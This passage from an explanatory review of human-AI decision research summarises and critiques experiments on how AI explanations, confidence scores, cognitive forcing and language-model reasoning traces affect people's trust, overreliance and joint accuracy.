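The fourth experiment tested this account with 800 people, who all used the two-feature model. Nobody was asked to guess its predictions, which removed that anchor. Two of the flats had three bathrooms and one bedroom, and the smaller was only 350 square feet. Beside these flats, half of the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination, with a request to take it into account.

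| Experiment | In view during the final estimate | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the three-bathroom flats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The model's price and the person's guess at it | Less correction |
| 3 | The model's price and the person's own earlier estimate | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | The model's price | Less correction |
| 4, with warning | The model's price and a message about the layout | No significant difference |

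Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't, by roughly 0.35 standard deviations on each flat. Nobody in this experiment had guessed the model's predictions beforehand, so anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole explanation. Anchoring may still have added to the effect in the first two experiments, but the researchers can't say how much. The message improved people's corrections on average and closed the gap between the groups, as one would expect if the formula had been distracting people from the layout.

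Overload is therefore plausible, but I wouldn't treat it as established.

The message also told people what was wrong and asked them to adjust for it, which would help no matter why they had missed it. And in the first two experiments, the people who stayed closest to the inflated price had seen the two-feature formula, not the far more cluttered eight-feature one. A third possibility is that the formula made the price look justified. Someone who can see that each bathroom adds $350,000 knows where the $1.5 million came from, while someone who can't see the formula may be surprised by the price and look at the flat again. The researchers did not track where participants looked or ask them to think aloud, so the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

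### Understanding and trust measured side by side

Smaller studies of other kinds of systems also suggest that understanding and trust don't always go together. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper. The recommender found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from their listening histories and used 100 decision trees to choose the songs.

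The explanations varied in *soundness* (how truthful each part was) and *completeness* (how much of the system they covered). The soundest showed a sample of the real decision trees. The least sound replaced all 100 trees with a single question about one feature, such as loudness. The most complete included a flow chart of the whole process and listed all 15 similar listeners, while the least complete listed five.

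Kulesza and colleagues scored understanding by counting participants' correct statements about the recommender and subtracting incorrect ones. They measured trust by adding two ratings: whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. People whose explanations were both sound and complete took three of the top four places for understanding, and most of them also gave high trust ratings. In the other groups, better understanding did not go with higher trust. People with complete but unsound explanations had the second-best average understanding but gave the three lowest trust scores. One person in this group couldn't see why the system kept going back to loudness and ignored everything else. People with sound but incomplete explanations trusted their explanations more than this group did, but understood the recommender less well.

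This trust was partly well placed, since people doubted the explanations that really were oversimplified. But they were less good at saying what was wrong, and mistakenly rated these explanations as incomplete too. The ratings were of the explanations, not the recommender. The closest thing to a rating of the recommender was satisfaction with the songs, and people who understood the system better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied. With four or five people in each group, Kulesza and colleagues can show that such patterns occur but not how common they are. The researchers also measured how well people could describe the system, which may not match how well they could predict it, as in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game.

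Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, measured people's predictions directly. They showed 231 people short clips of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Participants predicted the car's next moves in four clips, first without an explanation and then with one. Every explanation described the same driving rules, either as a decision tree, program code, plain text or simplified text with indentation.

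Each prediction scored +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the person's confidence, which ranged from 0.2 to 1. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it. Someone who was wrong about a clip with confidence 0.4 and then right with confidence 0.8 would gain 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2 points. The researchers estimated that the tree raised people's scores by 2.5 points more than the simplified text did, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 8. People with the tree also got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right. The tree's advantage was smaller for people with little computer science experience.

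Participants nevertheless rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. A developer who picked the format by asking users would have chosen the one that least helped them predict the car. The researchers found no significant difference in trust between any of the formats.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trust questionnaire may well have been too insensitive to detect the effect of an explanation. Before making predictions, each participant watched a one-minute video that ended with the car either reaching the finish line or crashing. Seeing the crash made people's general attitude less favourable, but it had no significant effect on their trust ratings either. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that people watching a simulation may not have felt that anything was at stake, as Jacovi and colleagues would require for trust.

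### Judging one answer at a time

*Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) tested whether people's trust was calibrated answer by answer, because a rating of the whole system can't show this. The study used a small language model that answers questions requiring two facts, such as who is the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded Ignite! Learning. A separate program split each question in two, in this case into who the businessman is and who his mother is. The same model was then asked both sub-questions.

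A reader can check the sub-answers against the main answer. If the model correctly names Neil Bush as the businessman but gives a different mother from the one in its main answer, at least one of those answers is wrong. The sub-answers did provide some evidence about whether the main answer was right, since the model got 85% of them right when its main answer was right and 64% when its main answer was wrong.

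In the main study, 50 people judged whether the model's answers to 100 questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. In the conditions compared here, participants did not see the passages that contained the facts, so they couldn't easily look up the answers. They judged correctly 58.2% of the time when they saw only the question and the model's answer. Adding the sub-questions alone made no significant difference, but adding the sub-questions and the model's answers to them raised the figure to 63.5%.

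Nearly all of the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. They accepted about 83% of the right answers without the sub-questions and 82% with them. The reported averages imply that acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 67% to about 55%. Of these studies, this one gives the clearest support for the third link in the chain, although people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

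The benefit would be hard to see in ordinary use. The model was right on 91% of the full set of questions from which the researchers drew their 100. If people accepted right and wrong answers to the full set at the same rates as in the study, they would judge about 79% of answers correctly, with or without the sub-questions. Errors would be rare, so rejecting one more percent of the right answers would lower the score far more than catching one more percent of the errors would raise it. Accepting every answer would score 91%. This is only a rough guide, because people might become less suspicious of a system that was nearly always right.

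The quality of the sub-questions also mattered. The program that wrote them had used hints from the dataset, which real users' questions would not include. When Xie and colleagues tried three other programs for splitting questions, people's accuracy was between 53% and 58%, no better than when they saw only the model's answer.

Unlike the explanations in the pricing experiments, the sub-questions don't show how the model reached its answer, because it answered each main question directly without using them. Instead, they let people spot-check whether the model gets the facts that a good answer would need right. The study is good evidence that people can use such checks, but weaker evidence on whether following a system's own reasoning has the same effect.

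Participants in this study also only had to decide whether an answer was right. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) caution against treating such substitutes as evidence about real decisions, because neither success at predicting a system nor favourable ratings of it reliably show how well people will decide with its help. The pricing experiments support this. The two-feature formula had clearly lower simulation error and, at first, higher stated confidence, but the accuracy of final estimates for ordinary flats differed by at most about $16,000 between the four groups, or roughly 1% of the average price.

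### Experts, stakes and larger models

The researchers made better use of the pricing formula than their participants did. They read it, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed a flat to exploit that weakness. The participants had the same formula, but they were pricing one flat after another and nobody had asked them to look for faults. A model that people can simulate may therefore help someone who looks for its mistakes before anyone uses it, even if it does little for the people who use it afterwards. None of these studies compares the two roles directly.

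Expertise might also matter. An estate agent would probably find the figure for a third bathroom absurd, while a layperson may not know what one is worth. But technical knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools for interpreting models.

The participants in the pricing experiments also had little to lose, since they received a fixed fee of between $1 and $2.50 whatever their estimates. A buyer spending their own money might study a strange flat for longer. The sessions were short, and in the first three experiments the researchers always put the odd flats last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. These experiments therefore can't show how trust develops after a mistake that the user understands. Someone who knows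 that the model goes wrong only on flats with too many bathrooms could reasonably keep trusting it on the others, whereas someone who can't see how it works might lose confidence in it altogether.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger systems. The researchers made the simple and complex models equally accurate so that only the presentation varied. In fields such as image recognition and language, complex models tend to be more accurate, so a developer who wants a simple one may have to accept more errors. The closed-box results probably apply to larger systems better than the others do, because participants couldn't tell that the box contained a simple sum and not a neural network. But nobody can show the workings of a large neural network as a few weights beside its answer, so the results for visible formulas can't establish what happens when people read a different kind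 of explanation.

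## When do explanations improve joint decisions by people and AI?

The last step in the argument is that calibrated trust leads to better decisions. To test this, researchers need three scores: the person's alone, the AI's alone and the one they reach together. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *complementary performance* for a joint score higher than both of the others. Ana made 84 correct decisions with an AI that scored 80 alone. This is complementary performance only if she would have made fewer than 84 correct decisions without the AI.

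Many earlier studies showed only that people did better with an AI that gave explanations than they did alone. Bansal and colleagues compared such studies and found that the AI alone would usually have done better still. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The apartment-price experiments showed the same pattern. When the AI is this much better than the person, an explanation can raise scores just by making people agree with the AI more often, as it would have for Ben.

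### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which neither the person nor the AI was clearly better at the task. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. In two of the tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, people judged whether each review was positive or negative. The third task used multiple-choice reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, close to what people had scored alone in pilot studies.

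Some participants worked alone, while others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The rest saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME identified as most influential, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which was higher than they would have scored by copying the AI.

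People and the AI achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but the explanations did not improve it. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. People who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, which is not significantly different from 89%.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI judges 50 reviews and gets 42 right and 8 wrong. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more of the right answers and one more of the wrong ones, their total score stays the same, so it doesn't show that they now miss an error they would otherwise have caught.

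It isn't surprising that people found the wrong LSAT answers more convincing with an explanation, because the explanation made a competent case for the wrong answer. The researchers took their explanations of the correct options from a test-preparation book. The book didn't explain the other options, so the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each of them.

The book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people judged correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned the right answer after each review, may have relied on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes.

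Better explanations did not solve the problem. In one version, a researcher hand-picked the most convincing phrase in each review. The display showed evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low, and only for the AI's answer otherwise. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who used this version called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

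### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld, who both worked on those experiments, later proposed a reason for results like these. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI arrived at it. For example, a person can work through every step of a price formula and still not know what the flat is worth.

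The same explanation format, such as highlighting, can let people verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, a reader can quickly confirm the answer. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can confirm only that the praise is there. The review may still call the film terrible at the end, so the reader has to read all of it to check the AI's answer.

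Fok and Weld think a bad explanation will only rarely alert the user to a wrong answer, despite some people's hopes, because an AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible. One exception is when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the user may reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

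This argument gives faithfulness a smaller role than much of the field does. When someone is deciding whether to accept a particular answer, an explanation that misdescribes how the AI found it can still be useful if it proves that the answer is right. Fok and Weld limit their claim to such decisions. They add that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do and help developers find faults in it.

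A verifiable explanation can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let users recognise every correct answer. A user who is right 80% of the time without the AI accepts its correct answers and classifies the rest alone, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. A user who is right 50% of the time without it reaches 55%. Both users know exactly when to trust the AI, but the first does better because they classify more of the remaining images correctly.

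To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | In 3, but the AI's answer and confidence achieved it without an explanation |
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |

The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes and on a classification that Fok and Weld made themselves after the results were known. The successes also came from a narrow range of tasks, answering questions and solving mazes. Many important decisions allow little verification however good the explanation is, since nobody can check today, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

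### The cost of checking

People may not verify an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they expect to gain from it. Sometimes they accept the AI's answer because the expected gain doesn't justify the effort.

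For someone who would otherwise accept the answer, a simple version of this choice is to check when

*p* × *q* × *G* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* is the chance that checking catches and corrects the error, *G* is the gain from correcting it, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and correcting an error is worth $1. The table compares a good explanation with a poor one.

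| Explanation | Expected gain from checking | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: catches 50% of errors | 0.20 × 0.50 × $1 = 10 cents | 5 cents | Yes |
| Poor: catches 30% of errors | 0.20 × 0.30 × $1 = 6 cents | 15 cents | No |

With the poor explanation, accepting every answer is sensible, because checking would be worthwhile only if the error rate rose above 50% or the gain rose above $2.50. The good explanation is not worth reading if the error rate falls below 10%. So as an AI improves, people have less reason to check it, and the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

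People act on their estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. If a fluent explanation leads someone to believe that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the expected gain from checking falls to 2.5 cents even with the good explanation, and they stop checking. An explanation can therefore make checking easier and still increase overreliance.

The inequality also leaves out false alarms. If checking leads the person to reject 10% of the AI's right answers, at a loss of $1 each, it costs them another 0.80 × 0.10 × $1 = 8 cents on average, and the good explanation would no longer be worth using.

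Accepting an AI's answer without checking it can be reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. This person should accept the AI's answer, but by the usual definition they have overrelied if that answer is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by whether the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. This is fairer to the person but makes reliance harder to measure, because researchers have to know how well each could have been expected to do.

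### Testing the costs with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

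The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but did not noticeably change it in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a large maze takes a lot of effort, while following a line through it is still fairly easy, so the explanation saves much more work than it does in a small maze.

The researchers then replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right". In the two larger maze sizes, people overrelied more with the directions than with the line, and the directions were no better than no explanation. I find this result the most convincing, because the two formats contain the same information and differ mainly in how hard they are to use.

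In an experiment with 114 people, participants also overrelied less on the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking its answers perfectly would earn a participant only an extra fifth of a cent per answer on average at the lower rate, which gives them little financial reason to trace a path through a huge maze. The flat fees in the apartment-price experiments may therefore have increased overreliance.

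Another experiment measured how much participants valued the explanations. They could solve a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion, or for fewer credits with the path as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. People seem to value an explanation more when it saves them more work.

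In an exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes even easier to see. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the group was very small, and an AI that could mark its own mistakes could correct them instead.

The other maze results have a similar limitation, because the researchers designed every wrong path to contain a visible fault. A language model may support a wrong answer with an argument in which the reader can see no fault, as with the LSAT explanations. The experiments show that easy, conclusive checks reduce overreliance, but not how often real systems can provide them.

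### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

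People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference to either result, and neither did showing its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give these features less attention.

That advice may be too broad. The analysis compared experiments with and without explanations, regardless of what kind of explanation they used. If Fok and Weld are right, most explanations don't help people verify anything, and the few that do would barely change the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other features of the experiment, but they had too few studies to test this. Their result is good evidence against adding explanations to every system, but weaker evidence against designing an explanation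 that makes a particular answer easy to check.

The relative ability of the two partners mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the joint score was usually higher than either score alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the joint score was usually lower than the AI's (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design on different tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

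Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched for studies, decided which to include and extracted the figures, and they update the analysis as new studies appear. The first published version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included a score for AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35).

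In this analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Explanations could have this effect simply by making people accept more answers from a superior AI, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 analysis. The reported benefit is relative to people working alone, whereas complementary performance requires doing better than the better partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

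The automated method also carries some risk of error. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent from a different developer agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after reading them in full. The researchers attributed its disagreements to papers it couldn't open. The main result is probably reliable, since it closely matches the 2024 result, but a finding about one feature deserves more caution.

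### Showing confidence instead

A confidence score can help people decide which answers to check, though it doesn't make those answers easier to check. In the worked example, the good explanation was worth reading only when the AI's chance of error was above 10%. A person who could see the AI's confidence score would therefore check the answers scored below 90% and accept the rest.

This works only if the confidence scores are accurate, meaning that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their review classifier's scores before showing them to anyone, because the raw scores were unreliable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens without such a correction. They asked 126 people to recognise cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion.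 The AI's accuracy was 70% for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average stated confidence | Improvement in accuracy after seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 percentage points |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 percentage points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 percentage points |

People who saw inflated confidence followed more wrong advice, and people who saw understated confidence rejected more correct advice. Only about a quarter of each group noticed the problem, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. A confidence display can change what people do without changing how much they say they trust the system.

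In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters now recognised the problem. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of the right ones, so their results did not significantly improve. Many people who learn that an AI's confidence scores are too high seem to conclude that the AI itself is worse than they thought, instead of adjusting the scores down.

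### Making people think first

Another approach is to keep the same explanation but make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) using *cognitive forcing*, an idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists or pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

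Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covers 199 people. The figures below are for picking the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
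| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had never seen its suggestions, so making people think harder didn't fully undo the influence of a wrong answer.

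People also tended to overrely less on the AI with the designs they liked and trusted less, so their ratings were again a poor guide to which design helped them catch errors. With forcing, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better on the complete task, including the choice of a replacement, when the AI was wrong. People who don't enjoy it also improved at finding the ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups.

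### Doctors and medical images

Most of these participants were members of the public working on unfamiliar tasks. Professionals should be better at verifying an answer, but their time is more expensive. On a difficult scan, the area an explanation highlights may also be where a doctor would have looked anyway.

The clinical evidence is still limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight provide little evidence about doctors' decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave heatmaps high ratings for trust and ease of understanding. Another compared three kinds of explanation by testing them on 118 participants who were not medical experts.

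In a more direct test from the review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Across all 875 readings, the surgeons gave about 45 more correct answers with the prediction than alone, and about 7 more when the heatmap was added. This is roughly consistent with Fok and Weld's argument, since a heatmap shows which parts of the scan influenced the AI but not whether its diagnosis is right. The study can't rule out a small benefit from the heatmap. The surgeons also went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

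*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result. But the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so someone who accepted every suggestion without reading the explanation would have had a perfect score.

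## How does reading a language model's reasoning change trust?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, might work through a sum line by line, notice a slip and start again. People need no technical training to read one, so a trace seems to make a large model as easy to follow as a short price formula. But following a trace is easier than checking it, and readers often have no other way to tell whether the answer is right. (Whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer is a separate question.)

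### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots also explain answers without showing a reasoning trace, by adding a few supporting details. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first had 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained an answer, the more they could rely on it. Participants became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, and they asked for sources to check its claims.

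Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search tool built on language models. The replies varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because a link lets the reader check a claim elsewhere, while an explanation is more text from the same model. The links have to be accurate, though, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources.

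People who saw either an explanation or sources were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. This is another drawback of a persuasive explanation when the model's answer is wrong, because a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. Explanations with visible faults can therefore help people reject an answer. The evidence is limited, because the contradictions arose naturally and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. A smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, had similar results.

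### Length and confident wording

Some features of an explanation affect trust without giving any evidence that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

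In an illustration from the paper, a model has 46% confidence in its answer, but a reader of its explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be correct. Comparing people's estimates with the model's confidence can reveal a *calibration gap*, where people's estimates match the model's real accuracy less well than its internal confidence does. It can also reveal a *discrimination gap*, where people are worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

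People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% right, and participants may have expected a commercial system to do better.

Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. The choice of questions can't account for this effect, because the researchers varied length in a second experiment. They also varied how certain the opening words of each explanation sounded. Both gaps narrowed when this wording matched the model's internal confidence, with hedged language for doubtful answers and firm language for likely ones. As with the confidence percentages in Li and colleagues' experiment on city photographs, people could make good use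 of a signal about reliability as long as it was accurate.

### Do traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the long traces that reasoning models write, which neither of the earlier experiments did. The researchers used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that lets users see its full traces. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to engage with an explanation but would struggle to solve most of the problems themselves.

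The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw the full traces, and the third saw summaries of them, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The fourth saw a short argument that each answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it. Another model wrote these arguments from the question and answer, without using the trace.

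| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. Their figures don't show this for traces, since people who saw a trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost the same share of the wrong ones. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for right answers, 60.9% and 76.0%.) The claim fits one-sided arguments somewhat better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but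 they raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased *false trust* compared with showing the answer alone. The last column of the table shows the opposite, and the reason lies in how they define the term. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it is

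*w* / (*r* + *w*)

where *r* is the share of right answers that people accept and *w* is the share of wrong ones. For people who saw only the answer, this is 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3%. For people who saw the trace, it is 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0) = 41.9%. The number of wrong answers they accepted hardly changed, but those answers made up a smaller share of the total because people accepted more right ones. The answer-only group did worst because its members were close to guessing, so almost half of what they accepted was wrong.

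False trust is useful for estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong when someone accepts it, but it is a poor measure of overreliance. If half the answers are right, a group that accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones has a false-trust rate of 40%. A more cautious group that accepts 50% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones scores worse, at 44%, although it accepts fewer wrong answers.

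The sample is too small to establish whether traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments. Treating those judgments as independent gives a margin of error of roughly 13 points for the difference between the trace and answer-only groups on right answers, so the observed rise of 14.6 points is only just distinguishable from chance. On wrong answers, the margin is about 14 points, so traces could have made people noticeably more or less likely to accept them without the experiment detecting it. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and four of the problems were the same for everyone.

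There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that people accept an answer when its trace seems to make sense to them. After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The paper's percentages imply these counts for the group that saw full traces:

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
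|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer most of the time, even if it was wrong. They found the trace helpful for 51% of wrong answers and 62% of right ones, so feeling that they understood the reasoning was only a weak sign that the answer was correct. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

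Participants found one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases and traces helpful in 56.5%. This is odd because the question was about how the model had reached its answer. The model had at least produced the trace on the way to its answer, while a different model wrote the argument afterwards.

### Arguments for and against an answer

A one-sided argument always supports the answer, right or wrong, so readers learn little from that support. Asking a model to argue both sides might help if the case against a wrong answer tends to be stronger than the case against a right one. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the smallest share in any condition. They also accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only condition that improved both figures, but summaries of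 the reasoning trace also improved both, by less.

The reduction in wrong answers accepted is about seven judgments in a hundred, which is well within the margin of error. Overall, people who saw both sides and people who saw traces each judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, because the first group rejected more of the wrong answers and the second accepted more of the right ones.

These two effects balance only because half of the answers were wrong. If the model were right 80% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, those who saw traces would judge about 69% of answers correctly, and those who saw both sides about 65%. Accepting every answer would score 80%. Two-sided arguments would therefore be most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

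The argument against an answer may also be weak. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-R1 solves an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as a sign error or forgetting to halve the result, but doesn't show that the model made any of them. One could raise much the same objections to any solution, so a reader who takes them seriously may start to doubt correct answers. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, showing evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure had not significantly helped people judge the beer reviews.

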